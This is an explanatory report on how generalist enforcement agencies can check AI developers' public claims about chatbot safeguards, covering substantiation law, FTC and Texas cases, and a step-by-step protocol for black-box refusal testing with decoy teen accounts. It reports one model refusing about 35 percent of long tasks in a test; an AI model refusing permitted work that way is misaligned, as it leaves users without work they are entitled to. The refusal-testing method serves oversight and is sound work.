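# How generalist enforcement agencies can check developer claims about AI model safeguards

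## The agencies, the safeguards and what an outsider can see

Companies that offer AI chatbots publish statements about how safe their products are. A developer may write that its model refuses to help with weapons or self-harm, shows little bias, or is hard for criminals to misuse. The measures behind these statements are called safeguards, a term that covers anything meant to stop a model or product from causing harm. Public statements about safeguards fall under the same laws as advertising for mattresses or vitamins, so judging whether they are true is largely the work of generalist enforcement agencies. These agencies enforce broad laws, such as consumer protection law, across all industries and have few or no AI specialists.

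### The agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the best known of these agencies. It told the Senate that it is the only federal agency the law directs both to protect consumers and to promote competition in most sectors of the economy (FTC, 2026). In 1938, Congress gave it the power to stop "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it now has duties under more than 80 laws, on matters from telemarketing to the removal of intimate images posted without consent, so false claims about chatbots are only one of its many responsibilities.

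Each US state also has an attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer-protection law. The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), judged that these officials, rather than federal regulators, currently lead AI enforcement, mostly by applying consumer, civil-rights and privacy statutes that are not specific to AI. Outside the US, the nearest equivalents are consumer authorities such as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Union's data-protection authorities, which deal with chatbots because chatbots process personal data.

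The details differ, but these bodies can all open an investigation on their own initiative, compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions, and then sue, settle or fine. In the US, agencies usually compel companies through a civil investigative demand, an order for documents, answers or testimony issued before any lawsuit. The CMA can now fine companies for breaches of consumer law without going to court first, as Hobson, Caro and Pyrtek (2026) explain in *CMA's 5-Point Plan Signals Shift in Enforcement Priorities*.

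The FTC has less power to recover money for consumers than its reputation suggests. A 2021 Supreme Court decision ended its usual way of getting refunds. According to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026), the agency must now win an in-house proceeding and then file a second case in federal court, unless the company broke a specific consumer-protection rule. When that route is too slow, the FTC works with states that can obtain the money themselves.

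Federal policy has also narrowed what the FTC will pursue. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that people could have used to produce fake reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) says the agency still takes action against companies that make false statements about their AI products, which would include false claims about safeguards. Under a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026, a wrong output does not by itself break the law, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. The proposal concerns accuracy, not safety, but its reasoning seems to apply to safeguards too. One harmful answer would prove little, but the FTC could have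 a case if a company gave a false impression of how often such answers occur.

Few of the people who do this work are technologists. The FTC has requested 1,183 full-time posts for fiscal 2027, including 583 in consumer protection. Of those 583, 71 deal with privacy and identity protection and 69 with advertising practices. Congress funded 1,100 posts in total for fiscal 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*. About 250 employees left during fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number. The job announcements that the FTC Office of Inspector General lists from September 2025 were for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians.

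The agency does have an Office of Technology, which opened in 2023. The FTC describes the office's staff as specialists in fields including machine learning, security engineering and data science, but the budget request gives no headcount for it. In 2023, Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that about 12 hires would roughly double the number of in-house technologists. That implies about two dozen people for the whole agency, including its antitrust work, and the departures since then may have lowered the number.

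The states started later, and at least six of them (California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware) were bringing in technologists by June 2025, mainly for privacy cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025). In Europe, PPC Land's *EDPB presses EU for data sharing law as AI complaints strain regulators* reports that nearly all data-protection authorities gained staff between 2020 and 2024 but told the European Commission that they lacked specialised technical knowledge. In 2020, ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* covered research by the browser maker Brave, which found that only five of 28 European authorities had more than ten technology specialists. The CMA's unit for the largest technology firms, which handles competition more than consumer claims, has shrunk by 16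 percent since the start of 2025, according to Menon's *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers* (2026).

### The layers of a chatbot's safeguards

Several mechanisms together determine what an investigator sees on the screen, and only some of them are inside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three: refusals the model learned in training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

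The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. After a model has learned to produce text, the developer trains it further on how to respond, including when to decline. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity "jailbreak" tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved towards what it calls safe-completions, in which the training targets the safety of the answer itself. The model can then help with the harmless part of a request instead of refusing outright, which makes refusals harder to count.

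The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that whoever runs the product can place before every conversation and that users normally never see. Developers use it to correct weaknesses in the model. Anthropic found that its related models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and it addressed these problems largely by rewriting the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai.

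Filters are separate programs that examine the user's message, the model's answer or both. Some are simple, such as the blocklists and hash-matching included in a chart in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Other filters are AI classifiers, and the newest kind reads the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. Two products can differ only in their filters. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers added. Developers also change what their filters block from one release to the next. With Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic began to allow searches for security flaws in source code at all access levels, while still blocking them in compiled programs.

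In account monitoring, the developer looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations and can restrict or close an account. OpenAI is more conservative with accounts it rates as higher risk, and it has made Astra's safeguards better at using context from earlier conversations. A tester who sends two hundred prohibited requests from one account may therefore end up measuring how the developer treats a suspicious customer.

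Age controls apply stricter limits to users the service believes to be minors, so an investigator with an ordinary adult account will not encounter those limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* contained the company's first dedicated tests of behaviour towards under-18s.

### One model, several products

Suppose an investigator asks the same question about a drug overdose in three places: the developer's phone app, the help window on a shop's website, and the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The same model may answer all three times, but under different instructions. In the app, it has the developer's system prompt and any account information the service provides. On the shop's website, it has the shop's instructions, which may cover only returns and deliveries. Through the API, it may have no system prompt at all unless the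 caller writes one. Anthropic put its fix for self-harm conversations in the claude.ai prompt, so a business using the API would not have received it automatically. A statement that Claude handles such conversations well could therefore be true of the app and less true elsewhere.

Settings add to the variation, because many models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest settings in use, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. Its safety figures therefore do not cover the configuration a tester checks by picking the most powerful mode.

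The model answering a user can change during a conversation. When Fable 5's filters fire, the service may pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable had refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in one test. The notice of the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so anyone who saved only the visible text would have attributed the older model's words to Fable. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's covers all sessions, while the 35 percent comes from a set of difficult technical tasks.

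Filters also change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, but got a normal reply within days. In the same week Anthropic withdrew a safeguard that users could not see, which had made Fable less useful for building rival AI models. The disclosure was in a 319-page document, which Willison (2026) excerpted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A test result is hard to use as evidence unless it comes with the date, access route, account type and settings.

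### Three kinds of access

How much of this machinery an agency can examine depends on its access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines several kinds. Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and recording its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results.

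An agency has black-box access by default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to the way most people use ChatGPT, and an investigator with a subscription can begin the same day. But black-box access does not let a tester study the filters apart from the model, as Casper and colleagues note, so a refusal alone does not show which of the two produced it. This matters a good deal if the developer claims that the model itself has become more robust, but hardly at all if the claim is about the product. Queries also cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. Cen and Alur concede this limit, although they favour black-box testing as the minimum for any audit.

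An agency can compel outside-the-box evidence through a civil investigative demand, which can obtain testimony and documents such as test reports, prompt sets, filter logs and staff emails. Reading these documents takes patience and some technical help, but it is close to what the lawyers at these agencies do in every other industry.

It is unclear whether an agency could get white-box access and make use of it. Weights are files on a company's computers, so an agency could try to demand them. The developer would presumably fight to protect its most valuable trade secret, and even if the agency won, it would need secure hardware to run the model and people who knew what to look for. Given the staffing described above, most white-box evidence will probably come to an agency from the developer's own experiments or from a hired expert. Researchers disagree about how much an audit loses without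 white-box access.

### Outcome claims, process claims and system cards

The access an agency needs depends on what the developer claimed. An outcome claim describes what the product does, such as "it refuses requests for self-harm instructions". Anyone can test this by sending such requests and reading the replies. A process claim describes what the developer did or does, such as "we test every model before release". Using the model can't confirm or refute this, so the evidence has to come from records and witnesses.

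Many published figures that look like outcome claims are reports of a process. The 91.5% for Astra, for example, is the result of one test on prompts that OpenAI chose. If an agency wrote its own prompts and measured 80%, that would not show OpenAI's figure to be false. To check the figure, the agency would need OpenAI's prompts, the product settings, and the rules the grader (a person or program) used to decide whether an output counted as a refusal.

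Figures of this kind mostly appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The cards are long, technical and often candid. Anthropic disclosed the weakness in self-harm conversations in its own card, for example. They also need careful reading. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6* card that it built its main tests of disallowed content from cases its models were still getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. A footnote in its *GPT-5.5* card attributes a low score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Coverage is also uneven. According to the contents list of the GPT-5.6 card, the chapter on bias takes up less than a page, on page 32, while biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities fill more than twenty pages after it.

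Developers can revise system cards after publishing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and by September 9 the company had revised its account of how it tested the model's alignment and what those tests could establish. An agency that wants to hold a developer to a statement in a card should save a dated copy.

The statements below come from developers' pages from 2026. One of them, a claim about minors, is from OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The row on bias refers to a paired test, which uses two inputs that differ in only one trait, such as a name that signals race.

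| Subject | Developer and model | Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence it would take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests | Reported test result | The prompts, settings and grading rules; a rerun |
| Refusals | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | "High harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests" | Outcome | The number behind "high"; fresh black-box tests, one request per conversation |
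| Bias | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Performs comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations of bias and integrity | Reported test result | Both models' results and the test questions; paired tests on each |
| Misuse | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Outcome | Records of who tried, for how long and with what success; attempts by skilled outsiders |
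| Misuse | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Offline detection and threat disruption back up the refusals and filters | Process | Enforcement logs, written procedures, staff testimony |
| Minors | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently for users under 18" | Outcome, by comparison | Tests from accounts with a minor's age, on the new and old models; internal under-18 results |

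## What a safeguard claim promises and what evidence must stand behind it

Suppose a chatbot's download page includes the claim "Safe for teens. Refuses requests for self-harm instructions." Developers publish similar claims. Before anyone tests the chatbot, a lawyer at the FTC or in a state attorney general's office can work out what the claim promises and to whom, and then find out what evidence the developer had when it published the claim.

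### What the line tells a reasonable reader

The method comes from a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) summarized the principles from its earlier cases. Deception has three elements: a company says, omits or does something likely to mislead; the consumer it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and the point is material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or how they use the product. The agency does not have to find a customer who was misled.

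"Refuses requests for self-harm instructions" is an express claim, so its words establish its meaning. "Safe for teens" also makes implied claims. A parent could take it to mean that the refusals keep working over a long conversation, that they work on a 15-year-old's account, and perhaps that the company tested them on the kinds of messages 15-year-olds write. The FTC can often establish an implied meaning from the page itself, based on the nature of the claim and the phrases around it. When the meaning is less plain, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers read the page, such as a survey. If reasonable people could read a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one.

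Companies do not have to answer for every misunderstanding. The FTC borrowed an example from an old decision, in which bakers may sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. It might be similarly unreasonable for a parent to think the chatbot could never produce a harmful sentence under any pressure, but it would be reasonable to expect failures to be very rare.

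The FTC also reads an advertisement as a whole and considers its audience. It judges a claim aimed at children or the terminally ill by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and a claim aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This matters for system cards. A security engineer will understand that OpenAI's 91.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra describes one set of jailbreak tests, but a shop owner who sees it on a sales page may well conclude that the product blocks nine attacks in ten.

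The FTC generally does not act against puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously, and "the AI that cares" is probably puffery. But context can turn a boast into a claim. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and made them easier to believe. "Our safest model yet" compares the model with the company's earlier ones on something the company measures, so an agency could reasonably ask to see both sets of measurements, even though the phrase sounds like a boast. Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives a company little protection if it does not honestly hold the opinion, or if readers would reasonably take it as fact.

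Materiality is usually easy to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies advertise what they think customers care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. For example, a claim about self-harm safeguards would matter to a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager.

Claims about misuse are harder because the people at risk are mostly not the developer's customers. If a developer states that its model will not help criminals write malware, it could argue that customers choose the product for its writing or its price and would have chosen it without the claim. The presumption that express claims matter to customers helps the agency here, and so would evidence that banks, schools or other large customers asked about misuse before they signed. The FTC's AI settlements do not seem to have tested the developer's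 argument.

The FTC is also slower to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Chatbots are cheap and many people use them daily, but users cannot easily judge the safeguards. Most users never send a prohibited request, and a parent may not find out whether the self-harm refusals work until a child is already in trouble.

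### The evidence a company must already hold

In 1972 the FTC ruled on Pfizer's claim in advertisements that a sunburn product would anaesthetise nerves in burned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the agency required the company to have a "reasonable basis" for claims of this kind before making them. The law-review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that an advertiser without such a basis breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

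The FTC restated the rule in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before it makes an objective claim. It reasoned that anyone who makes such a claim implies that they have good grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew those grounds did not exist. A company without good grounds therefore misleads its customers about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

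To decide how much evidence a claim needs, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For the teen line, most of these factors point towards a demanding standard. A false claim could contribute to a death. Large developers already run automated safety tests before major releases, so another test set would cost them little. Expert opinion gives less guidance. Specialists have not settled how many prompts, which kinds of attack or what grading rules make an adequate refusal test, so a developer and an agency could probably each find a qualified witness to support their position.

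A company that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must also have at least the tests or studies it describes. System cards contain many such statements. If OpenAI reports 91.5%, it needs to have a test that produced that figure. It also needs support for anything else readers would reasonably infer, for instance that the tested version had the same filters as the one on sale.

A company must also have the evidence before it makes the claim. The FTC considers later evidence for limited purposes: to decide whether a case is worth bringing, whether a gap in the earlier evidence had any practical importance, and how broad an order should be. If later tests prove the claim true, the FTC considers a complaint "often inappropriate", partly because its staff are needed for other work.

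### Winning without measuring the model

An agency that alleges a claim is false has to prove that the product doesn't behave as claimed. For the teen line, it would need to choose prompts, send them from accounts with a minor's age, grade the answers, and defend each of those choices against the developer's experts. If it instead alleges a lack of substantiation, it has to prove that the developer's evidence doesn't adequately support the claim. It saves a dated copy of the line, asks for whatever the developer relied on, and compares the two. Under the 1984 policy, the FTC asks by informal letter and turns to a civil investigative demand if necessary.

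Much of that comparison takes little technical skill. A lawyer can tell from the documents if the developer has no test at all, or if it ran its test after publishing the claim, on an earlier model, or only from adult accounts. If the developer produces a large, recent test of the right product, the dispute is then over whether the test was good enough, and the agency needs an expert nearly as much as it would to prove the claim false.

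The agency does not have to decide at the start whether to allege that a claim is false or only that the developer lacked evidence for it. In its AI cases, the FTC has typically described a claim as "false or unsubstantiated". But parents might want to know more than that the developer lacked evidence, because the chatbot may still refuse every self-harm request even if the developer never checked.

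### How the FTC and Texas showed the gap

According to the FTC, DoNotPay had no test to support its claims. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), it promised customers "Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time". It also displayed praise that it attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written the piece for a youth blog hosted by the newspaper. In the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned another feature, which supposedly checked a business's website for legal violations using only the business's email address.

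The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's staff had never tested the quality or accuracy of its legal documents and advice. When it announced the final order, the FTC added that the company had not retained lawyers to do so either. Investigators did not have to grade any demand letters to allege this lack of testing.

The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* (January 2025) requires the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from repeating its claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC defines this as tests or other evidence based on professional expertise, which qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

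Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for telling AI writing from human writing, at one point for $49 a month, and advertised that the tool was right 98.3% of the time. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint* traces that figure to a group of students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took the 98.3% from their results on academic text.

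Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, but the company had not adjusted the students' model or tested it on that kind of text. The students had also published their results on a mix of human and AI writing outside academia, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and their model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC could therefore make its case by comparing an advertisement with a public web page, and its complaint mentions no testing by the agency.

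The two lower figures measure different things. The 74.5% is the tool's best result for accuracy, which is the share of all texts, human and AI, that it sorts correctly. The 53.2% is the share it sorts correctly among AI texts only. The FTC confused the two in its press release, which gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 percent, and an official added that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If half the test texts were human and both figures came from the same run, the tool would have sorted roughly 96% of the human texts correctly. It would then have missed many AI texts but seldom flagged human writing as AI, making it much better than a coin toss for a student who fears a false accusation of cheating. Workado's 98.3% was still unsupported on either measure.

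The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence for any claim about how well its detector works, both when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. The evidence must be timely and sufficient in quality and quantity. The DoNotPay order does not mention timeliness. A chatbot developer would find the timeliness requirement harder to meet than most companies would, because its model, system prompt and filters may all change within weeks of a test. The Workado order does not require any payment, but after a final order, each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

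Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined because it thought the order's duty to hold and keep evidence was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) outlines a provision that would have required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title.

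The FTC's case against Evolv, which makes AI-powered walk-through scanners for schools, stadiums and hospitals, relied partly on what happened when customers used the product. Evolv had installed its scanners in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely promised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that in a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives 58% of the time.

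Evolv might have been able to defend its detection claims at a high sensitivity setting and its convenience claims at a low one, but it had advertised both together. Chatbot filters have the same trade-off, since a developer can always raise its refusal rate by blocking more harmless questions. If a company advertises both a high refusal rate and a helpful assistant, the lawyer should ask whether it measured both in the same configuration.

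In his concurring statement on that case, Ferguson (2024) explained that Evolv had also advertised a study by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), lets schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excludes schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after using some for more than 45 days, presumably because they had seen how the product worked. Evolv paid nothing.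 Even so, Ferguson thought the cancellation right was at the very edge of the FTC's authority, and Holyoak dissented from it. The order also covers claims that a company makes through a product's name. By the same reasoning, a developer could make a claim just by calling a setting "Teen Safe Mode".

Texas faced a claim that would have been very hard to disprove by testing. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Both limits equal one in 100,000, so the claims can differ only in what the company meant by "critical" and "severe".

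The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced that the state had resolved allegations of false and misleading statements by Pieces. The underlying legal document was more cautious. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state called the advertised error rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces "may have violated" the Texas consumer-protection statute. Texas appears not to have published its own error rate, and clinicians would have had to check a vast number of summaries to measure a rate as low as the advertised one.

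The state accepted explanations instead. Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about the products' limits and risks. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said dealt only with that rate and was not a financial settlement. The public still does not know how often the software makes a serious mistake.

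### Questions for a test report

The Workado order lists the records the company must keep whenever it relies on a test. They include the protocol and the reasons for its methods and metrics, the test data and their sources, the steps taken to keep test data separate from training data, the reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, and all statistical analyses, including preliminary ones. Workado must also keep any test or complaint that calls its claim into question. A lawyer who has never trained a model can turn this list into questions about a refusal test.

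| Question | What to ask for | Where the answer mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company finish the test before it made the claim? | Dated results and dated copies of the claim | DoNotPay had not tested its documents or advice, the FTC alleged |
| Did it test the product on sale? | Model version, system prompt, filters, settings and account type | Evolv's detection and false alarms both changed with the sensitivity setting |
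| Do the test inputs resemble what customers send? | The prompts, their sources and the reasons for choosing them | Workado sold a tool for marketing copy on the strength of results for academic text |
| What counted as a failure? | Written grading rules, with borderline examples | Pieces had to explain its metrics or have an auditor substantiate them |
| Who designed, scored and edited the test? | Names, contracts, payments and earlier drafts | Evolv allegedly helped to shape the "independent" report that it advertised |
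| Had the model already seen the test material? | Records of how the developer separated training data from test data | The students behind Workado's model had kept the two apart |
| What did the other tests find? | All results, including unfavourable and unpublished ones | Workado advertised 98.3% when the same students had also published much lower figures |

The definition of failure probably deserves the most time. Chatbots often answer a dangerous question in part, for example by declining to give a dose but explaining in general terms how the drug causes harm. OpenAI's safe-completions training encourages such answers. If the grader counts every partial answer as a refusal, the refusal rate will be higher than under a stricter rule. The lawyer should read a sample of the borderline answers herself, which takes no training in machine learning. If a program did the grading, she should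 also ask how often human reviewers agreed with its grades.

Unusual test inputs can also make a safeguard look worse than it is in normal use. An agency that quoted the failure rate from OpenAI's deliberately hard test cases as the rate for normal conversations would be making Workado's mistake, but against the developer instead of in its favor.

### Vague wording and disclaimers

Developers can make an investigation harder by writing less precisely. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 has "high harmless response rates" contains no number to compare with a test. Companies with rates of 90% and 99.9% could both defend the word "high". An agency could still demand the underlying figure, since the phrase implies that Anthropic measured something, and could survey readers about how they understood the phrase. A rate of 60% would be hard to reconcile with the wording, but across a wide range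 above that, the agency would probably lose or not bother to sue.

A disclaimer is a weaker defence than vague wording. In its 1983 letter, the FTC warned that fine print may not correct a misleading statement, that readers may look only at the headline, and that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. Suppose the fictional download page added in small type that no system is perfect. That is true of a chatbot that fails once in a million requests and of one that fails once in five. A parent who read it under the teen line would still expect failures to be rare.

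A specific disclaimer could help the developer much more. If the developer stated on a page that about one in twelve jailbreak attempts had succeeded in its tests, roughly what OpenAI's 91.5% implies, readers would have some idea of what to expect. The developer would need evidence for that figure, but it would have far less to fear from an investigator who got one harmful answer.

### What the settlements leave open

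DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado and Pieces settled without admitting that they had broken the law, and no court weighed the evidence against them. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is violating the law, which requires much less than proof. A judge signed Evolv's order, but both sides had already agreed to it. Another developer could therefore contest the facts, the standard of evidence and the agency's reading of the advertisement. The settlements are still a fair guide to what the FTC will ask for, because it used nearly the same definition of adequate evidence in all three of its orders, under a Democratic chair and then a Republican one.

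None of the four cases was about a chatbot's refusals. Evolv comes closest, because its scanner was itself a safety measure. The substantiation rule covers all objective claims, so an agency would not need new law to challenge a claim about refusals. But it would have little precedent on what makes a refusal test adequate, and a large AI developer could afford to fight over that question for longer than Workado could.

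### False claims and capable products

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions over deceptive claims about AI or deceptive uses of it. It brought cases against Evolv and the face-recognition company IntelliVision later that year.

Rytr, a writing tool, was another of the original five, but the FTC's objection was that subscribers could use it to generate detailed reviews with no basis in their own experience. The case did not depend on Rytr having lied about its product. Ferguson dissented, joined by Holyoak. In his statement on DoNotPay the same day, he supported holding AI companies to the standards of honesty that apply in every industry, but objected to regulating "AI qua AI". He was chairman of the FTC when it reopened the Rytr case and set the order aside in December 2025.

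The FTC still pursues cases like Workado under that approach. Ferguson's Commission approved the final order in that case 3-0, a month after the White House published its AI Action Plan. But the FTC is now reluctant to bring cases over what a product could help someone do.

The FTC's case over a safeguard therefore depends heavily on whether the developer said anything about it. If a chatbot readily gives self-harm instructions to teenagers and its developer advertised that it refuses such requests, the FTC can pursue the advertisement. If the developer never mentioned refusals, the agency would have to argue that the product was unfair in itself, which looks less likely since Rytr, or that the silence was misleading. The 1983 letter gives the argument about silence some support, because the FTC explained there that selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. Selling a homework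 helper for 13-year-olds arguably implies some care about self-harm. But the FTC also said that an omission is not deceptive just because consumers would have benefited from the information.

This gives developers an incentive to say less about their safeguards, or to replace numbers with adjectives. The strength of that incentive is unclear, because schools and businesses want assurances before they buy and developers compete in public on safety. The FTC's restraint does not bind the states. Texas brought its case against Pieces under its own statute, and any attorney general with a similar law could examine a chatbot developer's claims in the same way.

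## Testing refusals through the public product

A lawyer can win a case over the claim "Refuses requests for self-harm instructions" by showing that the developer had no evidence for it, without learning whether the chatbot refuses. To find out, someone has to send the chatbot such requests and read the replies, which takes an account, a spreadsheet and patience. Journalists and regulators have run several such tests since late 2024. One of the best documented concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use separately or inside his social network X.

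### A protocol for someone with no technical training

People who test a chatbot for the first time tend to try things until it misbehaves and then take a screenshot. The screenshot proves that the chatbot can fail. It doesn't show whether the failure came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth, which matters a great deal if the developer only promised that failures are rare. An investigator who plans the test in advance gets a count, and a developer's expert will find a count harder to attack. For the fictional chatbot whose download page calls it "safe for teens", the plan could look like this:

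1. Fix the claim. Save a dated copy of the page and write down in one sentence what the test will check, for example: "On an account with a stated age of 15, in the phone app with its default settings, the chatbot declines requests for self-harm instructions." A result from the website or from an adult account might not carry over.
2. Write the requests before trying any of them. Forty would be a reasonable start. They should sound like messages from real teenagers, so complaints to the agency and advice from crisis-line staff are better sources than the investigator's imagination. Add about twenty harmless requests on the same subject, such as how to support a friend who self-harms. Anyone who tries out requests first and keeps the ones that draw bad answers will overstate the failure rate.
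3. Write the scoring rule at the same time. Sort replies into a few categories, such as refusal, partial answer, full answer and no usable reply, and decide which of them count as failures before seeing how many replies fall into each.
4. Open ordinary accounts, the way a customer would, without the agency's name or email address on them. Use several, so that account monitoring is less likely to distort the results. Accounts with a false age may need clearance from the agency's lawyers, though New Mexico's investigators have used decoy accounts of that kind.
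5. Send each request several times, in a new conversation each time. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal at ten o'clock and an answer at eleven. Five attempts would begin to show that variation. The number the whole test needs depends on how rare a failure the claim implies.
6. For every conversation, record the date and time, the country, the app or website, the model name and version on the screen, the type of account and the settings. Save the full transcript, including any notice about a filter or a change of model.
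7. Have two people score the transcripts separately, without knowing which product or which round of testing they came from. A third person settles disagreements. Keep the original scores, because frequent disagreement means that the rule was unclear.
8. Retest after any announced fix, with the same requests and some new ones on the same subject. The old requests allow a fair comparison. The new ones guard against a fix that only covers wording the developer has already seen.

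Submitting 40 prohibited requests and 20 harmless ones five times each takes 300 conversations. At three minutes per conversation, a paralegal would need 15 hours, or about two days, to type them. Each scorer would probably need a similar amount of time. Even a small state office could manage this workload.

### Nine reporters test Grok

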